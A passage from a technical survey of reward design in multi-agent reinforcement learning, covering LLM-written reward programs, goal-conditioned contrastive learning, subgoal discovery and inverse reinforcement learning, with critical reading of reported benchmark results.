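| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains are largest where teams without shaping rarely deliver anything. However, one baseline figure is inconsistent. Urgun and Gungor give 0.15 deliveries per episode for the team without shaping in Coordination Ring, which would be worth 3 points, not the reported 13. They also describe the rise to 7.65 deliveries as nearly 12-fold, but a rise from 0.15 would be 51-fold. A baseline of 0.65 deliveries would fit both the score and the description, so 0.15 is probably a misprint.

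These numbers compare generated shaping with no shaping at all, which is the easiest baseline to beat in Overcooked. Each reported program is also the best of its round, so luck in training may have helped it. The published spread covers episodes played by one trained team and doesn't show how much the result would change if the same program were used to train another team. The search was also not run without the three diagnostic measures, so the second round may have improved because of that feedback or because the language model had four more tries.

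### One reward for a family of scenarios

A reward designed for one kitchen might encourage the wrong route in another. If every new layout needs its own search, the designer no longer writes each reward by hand but still has work to do for every layout. GARDEN, which Urgun introduced in October 2026, is meant to avoid this by developing one reward program for a family of scenarios that share the same rules but differ in layout, team size or types of unit.

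Urgun used three kitchens to develop the Overcooked program and kept two others for the final test. The SMAX family had three battles for development and two for testing. The language model, gpt-6.1-sol, can read the source code of the environment and the learning algorithm, open recorded episodes and saved policies, and write its own programs to analyse them. It can also request up to two trial training runs for each candidate reward.

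There are six candidates, in three generations of two. Each candidate in a generation comes from a separate session, which has access to everything from earlier generations but not to the other session's work.

A program can keep a small memory that resets after each episode. In the two-pad room, it could use this memory to reward a robot only for its first step onto a pad, so the robot would get no extra reward for repeatedly stepping on and off.

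#### How the search found problems

In an adapted kitchen layout called Bottleneck, the language model analyzed eight recorded episodes and found that the second pot had stayed empty in all of them. It then wrote a reward that took account of which ingredients the kitchen needed, measured routes around walls instead of through them, and shared some of the credit for production between the cooks. The team trained on this reward used both pots. In a separate evaluation, its task reward was 33.5% higher than that of the team trained on the default reward.

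In a battle of five marines against six, agents trained with the language model's first draft of the reward won only 22 of 256 episodes. After examining the fighting and the missed chances to shoot, the model removed the penalties for individual units' deaths, kept a shared incentive to preserve the team, and revised the terms for attack, evasion and the end of the battle. The individual penalties had probably given each marine a reason to let the others fight. Agents trained with the next draft won 238 episodes.

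Both examples are drafts, each tested with one training seed, and Urgun does not print the programs that the search finally selected. Several things changed at once in each example, so the examples are better evidence of how the language model diagnosed a problem than of which change fixed it.

#### Choosing and transferring the program

A fixed formula makes the final choice. If $J_m(R)$ is the task return on development scenario $m$ of a team trained with program $R$, and $J_m^{\text{def}}$ is the return with the default reward, the program's score is

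$$S(R) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} \frac{J_m(R) - J_m^{\text{def}}}{\max(|J_m^{\text{def}}|,\, 1)}.$$

In Overcooked, an increase from 100 to 150 counts as 0.5. Win rates are never above 1, so an increase from 20% to 50% counts as 0.3. Neither the language model nor the test scenarios influence this choice.

Urgun then froze the winning program and used it to train new teams on the two unseen scenarios in each family. The new teams reused nothing that earlier teams had learned, so any benefit had to come from the reward. Compared with the default reward, the frozen Overcooked program raised returns by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and 52.5% in Counter Circuit, with ten training seeds per condition.

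For SMAX, Urgun also ran two simpler searches with the same language model and the same limits on candidates and trial runs. One gave the language model standard reports on training and earlier designs. The other followed *Eureka* by revising the best reward from the previous generation. Neither allowed it to run its own analyses. The table gives the win rates in the unseen battles and the cost of each search:

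| Training reward | 10 marines against 11 | Random teams of 10 | Average | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | none | none |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 | 3.5 million |
| *Eureka*-style revision | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 | 3.3 million |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 | 15.0 million |

Most of the 38.9-point increase over the default doesn't depend on GARDEN's special features, since the *Eureka*-style search gained 28.2 points and the search with standard reports gained 33.2. Most of the increase also comes from the marine battle, where the default reward works badly and every generated reward does well. The battle with random teams is a harder test of transfer because a generated reward can lower performance there, as the *Eureka*-style one did.

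GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over standard reports may come from its access to more evidence, but it also made more than eight times as many model calls. Urgun acknowledges that the comparison does not separate these effects. Each method had only one search, so a second search might have changed how the methods ranked. The ten seeds measure how much teams vary when they train on the same reward, but not how much the rewards vary.

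#### What the comparison leaves out

Each family needed 21 training runs, three with the default reward and 18 to assess the six candidates on all three development scenarios. Up to 12 trial runs could bring the total to 33. Each run took about five million steps, and a single graphics card was enough for all of them. This much training is easier to justify if the finished program works in many new scenarios, but Urgun has so far tested it in only two per family.

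The language model could also read the source code of the default reward, although the program it wrote could not call that reward. In Overcooked, that code already identifies the useful intermediate steps. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can improve on a human design, but not how well it would do without seeing one.

The 58.2% and 52.5% figures in Overcooked might be smaller if the default shaping faded out during training, as it does in JaxMARL's reference configuration, instead of staying constant.

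The test environments may also not have been entirely unseen. The two test kitchens come from the original Overcooked benchmark, so the language model may have encountered them in training. Su and colleagues raise this concern about multi-agent benchmarks in general. Urgun had also examined one of the two SMAX test battles in pilot experiments.

### Letting results set the numbers

A language model may know what matters in a task without knowing how much each thing should count. The method of Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, called LaRe, divides the work on that basis. The language model writes a function $\phi$ that turns the state and action into a few scores. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, these included the height of its torso, its steadiness and the force in its joints. A neural network $f$ learns to convert the scores into a reward for each step by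 minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f\big(\phi(s_t, a_t)\big)\right)^2\right],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward for episode $\tau$. In other words, the rewards for the steps should add up to the result of the episode.

Methods that redistribute returns without a language model usually fit their rewards to the raw state, so they can credit irrelevant features. In an example from Qu and colleagues, an agent searches a room for a hidden button that opens a door. The room also has a light switch that is easy to reach. Early successes will often include turning on the light, so the fitted reward may give the light some of the credit. A language model can leave the light out of $\phi$ from the start.

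To make the generated code more reliable, LaRe has the language model write five versions and combine them. It then runs the result on random states and sends any errors back to the model. In one six-agent navigation task, all of the functions ran with this last step and none ran without it. The scores in that task had an average correlation of 0.50 with the true reward, compared with 0.02 for the 26 numbers in the raw observation. The difference was smaller in a six-agent chase, where the average correlations were 0.12 for the scores and 0.01 for the raw observation.

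Qu and colleagues tested teams of 6, 15 and 30 agents in both tasks, with five seeds. LaRe beat every method that redistributed returns without a language model, and in some tasks it matched or beat training on the true step-by-step reward. Results fell sharply when all the agents received the average of their individual rewards, so giving each agent separate credit mattered. LaRe also worked in a task the researchers invented, where three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. Because the task was new, the language model is less likely to have relied on memorised solutions.

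In another comparison, the language model wrote the complete reward in the style of *Eureka*, including how to combine the scores. LaRe did better, which suggests that choosing the relevant quantities is easier for a language model than weighting them.

LaRe depends on more than variable names, though. Its prompt uses text from the environment's documentation to explain what the entries in the state mean. The main experiments also summed a dense reward and delivered the total at the end of the episode, so a slightly better attempt earned a slightly higher return. In the two-pad room, a reward of zero for every step would fit the data perfectly until the first success. After many successes and failures, the best fit would be the task reward itself, which is 1 when both pads are occupied and 0 when only one is.

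### Robots that assemble into shapes

*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate task reward during training. A group of robots must form a given shape, evenly spaced and without collisions, although each robot senses only its surroundings. From a verbal description, the language model writes a reward function that gives a robot 1 if it is inside the shape, is not colliding and has finished exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise.

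The language model also writes a simple controller. It pulls each robot towards the shape, pushes it away from its neighbours and keeps its movement in step with theirs. During training, each robot's network tries to maximise

$$Q(o, a) - \alpha\,(a - a_{\text{prior}})^2,$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $a_{\text{prior}}$ is the controller's action. The second term penalises the robot for departing too far from the controller, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

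In simulation, 30 robots trained on the language model's reward formed all 26 letters of the alphabet and covered 58.4% of each shape on average. A hand-designed control method covered 58.2%, robots trained on a hand-written reward covered 56.3%, and robots trained on a reward inferred from the control method's behaviour covered 54.1%. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of 7 or 8 points, but Zhu and colleagues also report fewer collisions and more even spacing than in the other two trained teams. Tests with eight real robots showed a similar pattern.

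The results don't show that the generated reward was better than the hand-written one, because only LAMARL's robots had the controller to guide them. Without it, robots trained on the generated reward for 4,000 episodes still collided and spaced themselves badly when forming the letters L and T. Zhu and colleagues report that the controller improved efficiency by "185.9%", meaning that robots without it needed about 1.86 times as many episodes. The controller therefore saved a little under half of the training.

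Besides the description, people gave the language model a series of questions to lead it through the problem and ready-made helper functions. Zhu and colleagues made 200 attempts with each version of the prompt and counted an attempt as successful if the code followed the same logic as their reference solution. The full prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time. Removing the questions reduced this to 40%, and removing the helper functions reduced it to 2.5%. In the two-pad room, a comparable helper might be a function called `is_on_pad(robot, pad)`, and whoever wrote it would already have solved the problem of the unlabelled entries.

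The full prompt still failed almost a third of the time. In LAMARL, the language model reviews its own work, or a person can review it instead. The method has no independent score for rejecting rewards that look plausible but encourage the wrong behaviour.

### Is reward engineering ending?

Su and colleagues argued in January 2026 that designing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete and that agents will increasingly coordinate through "semantic understanding rather than engineered numerical signals". They gave three reasons: language preserves a person's intention better than a weighted sum does, a language model can revise the objective as the agents and their surroundings change, and people can more easily check an objective they can read.

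The paper was more a forecast than a report of results. It acknowledged that direct demonstrations with several agents were limited, proposed five experiments that nobody had yet run, and predicted that people would keep refining generated rewards for the time being.

GARDEN is the strongest evidence for the first part. Su and colleagues predicted that an objective in language would still apply when the number of agents changed, and the SMAX program, developed with teams of five and eight, worked for teams of ten. But that program is a numerical reward, not an objective in language. Producing it took six candidates, dozens of training runs and 155 model calls, so this is still reward engineering, done mostly by a language model.

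The second part has less support. Urgun and Gungor's search and GARDEN both revise the reward between training runs and keep it fixed during each run. LaRe updates its network during training, but the scores written by the language model stay the same. None of these experiments changes the team's goal partway through training, and Su and colleagues themselves warn that frequent changes could make learning unstable.

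Shorter programs such as those of Field and colleagues should be easier to read, but this helps only up to a point, since the experts studied by Booth and colleagues misjudged rewards that consisted of four numbers. Su and colleagues propose asking 60 people to predict how agents will behave, basing some predictions on reward code and others on a plain-language description. Until someone runs that study, the claim that language makes objectives safer to approve is only plausible.

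All these methods also rely on meaning that people have already put into the software or its documentation, through named signals, readable source code, an explanation of the state or helper functions. Urgun and Gungor's search and GARDEN also need a task reward to choose between programs, and LaRe needs episode returns to fit its network. LAMARL needs neither, but it has no automatic way to check whether its reward is correct.

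The search would therefore give the wrong result for someone who wants the door kept shut. The code at the start of this section gives a reward of 1 for opening the door, so the search would select the program that trained the robots to open it most reliably.

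## Showing the agents the outcome wanted

The user gives the agents a *goal state*, an example of the outcome wanted, instead of a reward function or a description. For example, someone who wants the door kept shut could show the robots a room in which it is shut. The agents train to reach that outcome quickly and stay there.

Designers who show the agents a goal state don't have to decide how many finished items a collision is worth or find words that a language model will interpret correctly. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier brick-stacking robot whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms that needed careful weighting. An example of the finished stack could in principle replace all five terms.

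The team is also free to find its own way to the goal, whereas a shaping reward or a language model's plan favours the solution its writer had in mind. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* argues that people who want new strategies should not use dense rewards to push agents into known ones. A goal state also removes the loophole created by the pad bonus, because robots that take turns on the pads never open the door and so earn nothing.

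### Hindsight relabelling

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the policy $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ an extra input, the goal $g$. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it achieves $g$ and 0 otherwise. This reward is as sparse as a reward for winning, so adding a goal doesn't by itself make learning easier.

Hindsight relabelling provides the missing feedback by treating the outcome the agent reached as the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player has still learned how to hit a puck to that spot. Their algorithm stores each episode with its original goal, then stores it again with an outcome the agent reached as the goal. The second record is still accurate because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to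 them.

Suppose an episode in the two-pad room ends with the first robot on pad A and the second in a corner. The task reward is 0, but relabelling turns the episode into a successful example of reaching that arrangement. With enough such examples, the robots may learn to reach arrangements they have never tried, including the one that opens the door.

Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a row of on/off switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent loses a point at every step until the row matches a random target. A standard algorithm could solve the task with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible settings. With relabelling, it could solve the task with 50 switches, which have about $10^{15}$.

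They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift an object to a target. With relabelling, the arm learned better from a yes/no reward than from a shaped one. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method: every goal has a yes/no reward, and a known function, the *goal mapping*, picks out the goal that each state achieves. For the robot arm, this function returned the object's position and ignored joint angles, velocities and everything else, so somebody had to know which numbers gave the position.

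Relabelling is more complicated in teams because the outcome also depends on what the other agents did. If the first robot waited on pad A and the door opened, the record is useful only while the second robot still tends to go to pad B.

### Predicting collective outcomes

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* uses independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), which combines relabelling with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell true pairs from false ones. In ICRL, each true pair matches what one agent observed and did with an outcome that the whole team reached later in the same episode.

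To make a pair, the algorithm picks a moment from a stored episode and a second moment $\Delta$ steps later, where $\Delta$ is drawn at random with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\Delta-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta$ averages 100 steps if the episode is long enough. The algorithm then applies the goal mapping to all the agents' observations at the later moment. The network receives a batch of $K$ such pairs and is trained to match each action with the outcome that followed it.

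It does this with two encoders, which turn their inputs into vectors. One encoder, $\phi$, takes agent $i$'s observation and action, and the other, $\psi$, takes an outcome. The score of a pair is minus the distance between the vectors:

$$f(o^i, a^i, g) = -\lVert \phi(o^i, a^i) - \psi(g) \rVert.$$

If three outcomes are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from an action, the network gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% of being the one that followed. Training brings true pairs together and pushes false ones apart by minimising

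$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \log \frac{e^{f(o_k, a_k, g_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_k, a_k, g_j)}} + \log \frac{e^{f(o_k, a_k, g_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j, a_j, g_k)}} \right],$$

plus a small penalty that stops the sums in the denominators from growing too large. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right outcome for a given action, and the second is the probability of picking the right action for a given outcome.

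For any one goal, a fully trained network satisfies

$$e^{f(o^i, a^i, g)} \propto \rho(g \mid o^i, a^i),$$

where $\rho$ is the discounted probability that the team will be at $g$ after agent $i$ takes that action. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores. In training, it practises on outcomes that the team has already reached. During play, every agent receives the real goal and acts on its own observation, using a policy network that all the agents share.

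In the two-pad room, waiting on pad A should score higher than leaving it, provided the second robot often reaches B. A third robot with nothing to do would barely affect the outcome, so its actions should all get similar scores. It would no longer get credit for its teammates' work, but it would also have no signal for learning how to be useful.

### Results in StarCraft

The researchers tested ICRL on five battles in SMAX, with the goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero. They compared it with MAPPO and with IPPO, a version in which each agent learns from its own observations without a shared critic. Both received 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The table shows the highest average win rate that each method reached, with five seeds:

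| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (three marines against three) | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 8m (eight marines against eight) | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z (five mixed units against five) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_v_5z (three against five) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6h_v_8z (six against eight) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

ICRL's win rate in 3m was nearly three times MAPPO's, and it was the only method to win any battles on the other four maps. MAPPO's 36% win rate in 3m has a standard deviation of 49 points, which is about what would result if two of its five teams won 90% of their battles and the other three won none. The difference in 3m may therefore be mostly due to how reliably each method finds a first success.

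Peak win rates overstate how well a method does if its performance goes up and down. Across all the SMAX battles tested, the researchers estimated that ICRL had a 94% chance of beating MAPPO in a randomly chosen battle using peak win rates, and an 86% chance using final ones. In the two of these battles that were randomised scenarios modelled on SMACv2, MAPPO did better on average with five agents and ICRL did better with ten. The researchers suspect that the randomness leads teams to explore more widely, which helps methods that learn from reward.

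They also compared ICRL on 2s3z with two methods designed for sparse rewards, *MASER* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *LAGMA* (Na and Moon, 2024). ICRL reached a win rate of about 60% by 5 million steps, while the other two stayed near zero. In another of the paper's tests on 2s3z, ICRL's win rate was only 33% at 5 million steps and rose to 82% by 8 million. How quickly ICRL learns is therefore uncertain, but even the lower result is well above those of the other two methods.

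All the competing methods received only the reward for winning, so the experiments don't show that a goal state works better than a good shaping reward. The researchers don't claim that ICRL will always beat well-engineered methods that use rewards. They gave none of the algorithms a memory of earlier observations, which can matter when agents see only part of the battlefield.

#### Exploring before the first win

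On 2s3z, the researchers watched teams at different stages of training. The agents first fled to the edge of the map and died there, then learned to stand still and shoot. By 2 million steps, they had tried several strategies but had not yet won. Later they fired while retreating, concentrated on one target and moved as a group. Teams trained with IPPO continued to behave more or less at random.

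These descriptions cover selected moments and do not measure exploration. The timing also varies. In another test on 2s3z, teams were winning 8% of their battles after only 1 million steps. Still, ordinary exploration techniques did not produce the same result. MAPPO never won on 2s3z when the researchers added noise to its actions, added noise to its network's weights, or gave it a bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

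Relabelling alone was not enough to match ICRL either. The researchers kept the same goal mapping but replaced contrastive learning with four other ways of learning from relabelled episodes. The best of these imitated the actions that had led to each outcome and won 38% of battles after 8 million steps, compared with ICRL's 82%. A direct adaptation of hindsight experience replay won none. Replacing ICRL's two encoders with a single network reduced its win rate to 31%, which suggests that separate encoders help the team apply what it has learned to new goals.

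The method is simple, but its results are sensitive to how the encoder receives actions. StarCraft agents choose from a fixed list of actions, and ICRL gives its encoder the probability of every action on the list instead of just the chosen action. When the researchers followed the usual practice and gave it only the chosen action, the agents never won on 2s3z.

### Controlling a robot with several agents

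ICRL also works with continuous movements. The researchers divided a simulated robot among several agents, each controlling the joints of one limb, and asked them to move the robot to a random point on a disc with a radius of 10 metres. The table gives the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent within half a metre of the target:

| Robot | ICRL | Contrastive learning with one policy for the whole robot | IPPO |
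|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 271 | 235 | 7 |
| Half-cheetah | 902 | 903 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The half-cheetah reached the target and stayed there. The humanoid was at the target for only about three steps in every thousand, so it had hardly learned the task, even though it did better than the alternatives.

Dividing the robot among agents sped up learning on two of the three robots. The researchers suggest that each agent has less to search when it controls only one limb. The advantage on the ant was modest compared with the spread of 30 to 35 steps between seeds, and the half-cheetah's final result was the same whether or not the robot was divided.

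### The person behind the goal mapping

A goal state replaces the reward function, but somebody still has to choose which numbers define the goal. For StarCraft, the researchers chose a goal mapping that adds up the enemies' health and set the goal to 0, so the agents did not learn for themselves that enemy health was important. For the robots, the researchers chose the two numbers that give position. For a game of tag, they chose the distance between the prey and the nearest pursuer.

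Using total enemy health to define the goal in StarCraft may also help with learning. A team that loses with 30 points of enemy health remaining provides an example of how to reach 30. As the total falls in later episodes, the examples get closer to 0. MAPPO and IPPO could observe damage to the enemies they saw, but their reward did not indicate that this damage was progress. All the methods had the same reward, but ICRL also had a hint about what to pay attention to.

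The researchers tested how much this hint mattered by removing the mapping on 2s3z. The goal became a complete set of observations, which they made by taking a state from an earlier episode and setting every enemy's health to 0. ICRL did even better with this goal than with the total. The researchers suggest that the other numbers in the observations may help the team learn how the battle works.

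This is good evidence that ICRL can learn without a short list of relevant numbers, at least on one map. But the researchers still had to find the health entries to set them to 0, so human input was needed to define the goal instead of the mapping.

#### Copying a success in the two-pad room

A user who doesn't understand any of the 24 numbers could put both robots on the pads, wait for the door to open and copy the whole observation. The user would need a way to bring about one success, but no labels. But the copy also records which robot stood on which pad and the values of the 17 entries for other things in the room. If each of those entries is on half the time, whatever the robots do, and the robots are equally likely to take either pad, only one door opening in $2 \times 2^{17} = 262{,}144$ would match the copy exactly.

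| Goal given to the robots | What counts as success | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the whole observation | The same robot on each pad and the other 17 entries unchanged | How to produce one success |
| The door entry switched on | Any arrangement that opens the door | Which entry is the door |
| An ordinary observation edited to show the door open | A full match with the edited observation | Which entry is the door |

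The third row corresponds to the StarCraft test. An edited observation may describe a state that can never occur. In the two-pad room, this happens if the user switches on the door entry but leaves the pads empty. ICRL might still do something useful with such a goal, because its scores depend on learned distances rather than exact matches, but this isn't guaranteed.

Irrelevant entries in a goal state can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, trained single simulated robots from recorded data, mostly on manipulation tasks such as moving a cube. The average success rate in these tasks was 24.5% when the goal was a complete state and 60.6% when a person had picked out the entries that counted. A robot with the complete state as its goal has to match the position of its own arm as well as the cube's. In one successful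 run, the network's estimate of the distance to the goal stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target. In a simple maze where every entry in the state counted towards the goal, the type of goal made almost no difference.

It isn't clear why complete states hurt these robots but not the StarCraft team. One possible reason is that matching the less important numbers in a battle's state rarely interferes with winning, whereas a robot can spend effort on arranging its arm instead of doing its task. Another is that the StarCraft team could collect new experience as it learned, while the robots learned from a fixed set of recordings.

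#### Choosing the entries after training

Vélez García and colleagues propose leaving the choice of entries until the robot is in use. The user supplies an example $g$ and a list $q$ with a 1 for each entry that counts and a 0 for each that doesn't. A state $s$ is a success if

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,(s_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i q_i}$$

is below a set tolerance. In training, the algorithm tries many different lists, including random ones, so it doesn't need labels. The average success rate on the manipulation tasks rose to 55.0%, close to the result with hand-picked entries. The same trained policy could also pursue different goals, such as moving the cube or moving the gripper, although matching the cube's position and orientation together remained difficult.

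The user still has to provide the right list when setting the robot a task, but a policy like this could help them discover what the entries mean. In the two-pad room, a user could ask the robots to switch on each of the 20 entries in turn and watch the door, which will open within 20 tries if the robots have learned to control it. Nobody has tested this with a team, and it would not work for an entry that the robots have not learned to change.

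### Subgoals from the team's own experience

MASER and LAGMA try to avoid needing a person to choose the goal. They look for useful intermediate states in episodes the team has already played.

MASER gives each agent its own subgoal. It takes a stored episode and estimates how promising each moment was, both for the agent and for the team. If $V_i$ is the estimated future return for agent $i$ and $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the estimate for a team of $n$ agents, the subgoal is the agent's observation at the moment with the highest value of

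$$\alpha V_i + (1 - \alpha)\frac{Q_{\text{tot}}}{n}.$$

Jeon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so both estimates count. The agent then receives a penalty that grows with its distance from the subgoal. This distance is learned, and two observations are close if the agent rates its possible actions similarly in both.

In one 2s3z battle, MASER's subgoals put the healthy close-range fighters in front and had the more fragile ranged units attack from behind, a sensible tactic that nobody had described to the algorithm. Subgoals chosen at random led to worse results than MASER's. But Jeon and colleagues looked at the subgoals from that battle just before the team had fully learned the task, when its estimates already contained a lot of information about how to win.

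LAGMA gives the team a whole path to follow. It sorts similar states into groups and records the average return that followed each group. It also stores the sequences of groups that led to the highest returns. When the team moves into a new group on one of these paths, it receives a bonus of

$$\gamma \max\big(C(s') - \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s', \mathbf{a}),\ 0\big),$$

where $C(s')$ is the average recorded return for the new state's group and $Q$ is the team's current estimate. The bonus therefore corrects estimates that are too low. Staying in the same group earns nothing, so the team can't collect the bonus by standing still.

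#### Why they failed when only a win counted

Na and Moon say that the goal in most team tasks is not explicitly known and that agents can find it only through the reward signal. If every battle so far has returned a reward of 0, MASER's estimates reflect little more than the network's random starting weights, and all of LAGMA's paths look equally good.

The original tests of these methods used more informative rewards. MASER's "sparse" version of StarCraft drops the rewards for damage but keeps the usual bonuses for kills and victory, and it deducts 5 points for each ally that dies. LAGMA's sparse StarCraft tests used the same scheme. A team that loses to eight marines after killing four can therefore learn that it did better than a team that killed none. MASER beat the other methods in the sparse StarCraft battles that Jeon and colleagues tested, and LAGMA later improved on it.

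The near-zero scores on 2s3z show that neither method worked with a reward for winning alone, but subgoals may still help when some partial reward is available. ICRL could start learning earlier because it had a definition of the goal and could use the outcome of every lost battle.

#### Are the subgoals relevant?

Many methods that generate subgoals automatically encourage variety. Li and colleagues, who developed the language-based planner SAMA, argue that this produces many subgoals with little relevance to the task. In Overcooked, for example, moving a dish from one counter to another creates a new state but makes no progress on the soup.

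Their experiments support this only indirectly. MASER did poorly in Overcooked, but a low score doesn't show whether its subgoals were irrelevant or its agents failed to reach them. The criticism fits some methods better than others. MASER chooses subgoals by their estimated value rather than their novelty, so its subgoals are most likely to be irrelevant when its estimates are poor. LAGMA, which appeared after SAMA, takes its paths from the team's most successful episodes, but it can still reward irrelevant steps that happened to occur in those episodes, such as turning on a light on the way to the door.

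### Goals that no single state expresses

A picture of the finished work cannot express "never collide", because that requirement applies to the whole episode and the final state can look the same whether or not two robots collided on the way. It also cannot express "share the work fairly", because a served soup doesn't show who carried the onions. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* acknowledges that it may not always be clear how to state a task as a goal.

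A designer can often get around this by adding a record of the past to the state. If a counter shows the number of collisions, the goal can be "all items finished and no collisions". This works as a strict rule because the counter never resets within an episode. But after one collision the goal can no longer be met, so the agents have no reason to avoid a second. A penalty for each collision would still discourage the second one and would let the designer decide how much delay to accept to prevent a collision.

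Fairness is harder to specify. Suppose two counters record how many onions each cook has put in a pot. A goal of equal counts is met at the start, when neither cook has done anything. A goal of six onions each avoids that problem, but seven and six would count as a failure even though the cooks have done more work and shared it almost equally. The designer would need to accept a range of outcomes and decide how much inequality to allow, just as they would when writing a reward function.

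Some limits are easier to include. The user who wants to win a battle without losing the medic could specify a goal state in which total enemy health is 0 and the medic is alive, as long as the state includes whether the medic is alive. The goal can also be to keep the door shut, because ICRL's objective favours spending as much time as possible in the goal state.

Tasks where the aim is to get as much as possible don't have a natural final state. ICRL suggests ways to restate several other team games as goals, but does not test them. For Overcooked, it proposes setting the number of finished soups to $K$, where $K$ is the maximum or some very large number. A team that has never made more than three soups would then have to pursue a number far outside its experience. For three of the games, the proposed goal is to set the payoff to $K$. This assumes someone has already written a payoff function,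 which using a goal state was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that researchers usually define goals as a subset of possible states but sometimes express them in natural language. The goal of never colliding is easy to put into words, but the training algorithm would still have to detect collisions from the numbers.

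## Inferring the reward from behaviour, comparisons and results

A supervisor may recognise a good handover without being able to say what makes it good. They can't write a reward for it, explain it to a language model or choose one state that shows it. But they may have recordings of a team that works well, or be able to say which of two recordings they prefer. Some researchers estimate the reward from this kind of evidence.

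The main attraction of inferring reward from behaviour is that behaviour can reflect preferences nobody thought to mention. For example, two experienced cooks may always leave the same side of a narrow kitchen free, although neither would include this in a list of instructions.

Inferring a reward also has advantages over copying the behaviour. A copied policy works best in situations like those in the recordings, but a designer can use a reward to train a new team in a different building. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, add that it is hard to tell from each member's policy alone how a team coordinates or whether its members want different things.

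### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The observer knows the possible states and actions and how actions change the state, and looks for a reward function that explains recordings of an expert at work.

In a widely used version, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward for a recorded episode $\zeta$ is a weighted sum

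$$R(\zeta) = \theta \cdot \phi(\zeta),$$

where $\phi(\zeta)$ counts how often various things happened and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The method assumes that the probability of an episode is proportional to $e^{R(\zeta)}$. An episode worth 1 more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, so the expert can make mistakes but rarely makes expensive ones. The algorithm guesses the weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares the agent's counts with the expert's. If the expert rescued more people than the agent did, the weight on rescues goes up. This continues until the counts match.

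Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the observer assumes only that the expert acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it makes every policy optimal. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the observer cannot tell from that policy whether the expert's reward includes shaping.

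In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term *feasible set* for all the rewards that fit the evidence. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one.

### What changes with a team

Whether one agent's action was sensible depends on what the others were doing, so an observer who infers rewards from a recording of a team must make an assumption about how the agents' choices fit together. The usual assumption is that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium. The observer must also decide whether to infer one team reward or a separate reward for each agent. A single team reward leaves fewer unknowns, but members of a real team may care about different things even when they cooperate.

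For a single agent, all optimal policies have the same value. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that equilibria of the same game can have different values. In the two-pad room, two robots that never leave their corners are in equilibrium but earn nothing. An observer who assumes only that the robots are in equilibrium cannot rule out that they want the door open. Assuming that the team has found its best joint policy would rule this out, but it would mislead the observer if the team were stuck.

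Entropy regularisation also narrows the possibilities by assuming that agents place some value on being unpredictable. Such agents try every action occasionally and choose better actions more often, so the frequencies indicate how much better those actions are. *DIML* (2026) reports that Freihaut and Ramponi use this assumption to obtain uniqueness results. The approach works poorly for actions that agents rarely take. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the error bound depends on the inverse of the smallest action probability, and this inverse can be exponentially large in the worst case.

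That paper therefore aims only to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses to the other agent, rather than to recover one agent's exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies. Suppose the first robot always goes to pad A and the second always goes to pad B. The observer can't tell from the recordings whether the second robot would switch to A if the first went to B, or would go to B regardless.

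*MA-UITD* (2026) also starts from the finding that demonstrations do not uniquely determine the agents' rewards without further assumptions. It assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state the team reaches, and it uses a belief about what the other agents will do instead of requiring an equilibrium. A reward fits if, given that belief, it makes the actions an agent took more likely than the alternatives.

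#### Teammates who are still working each other out

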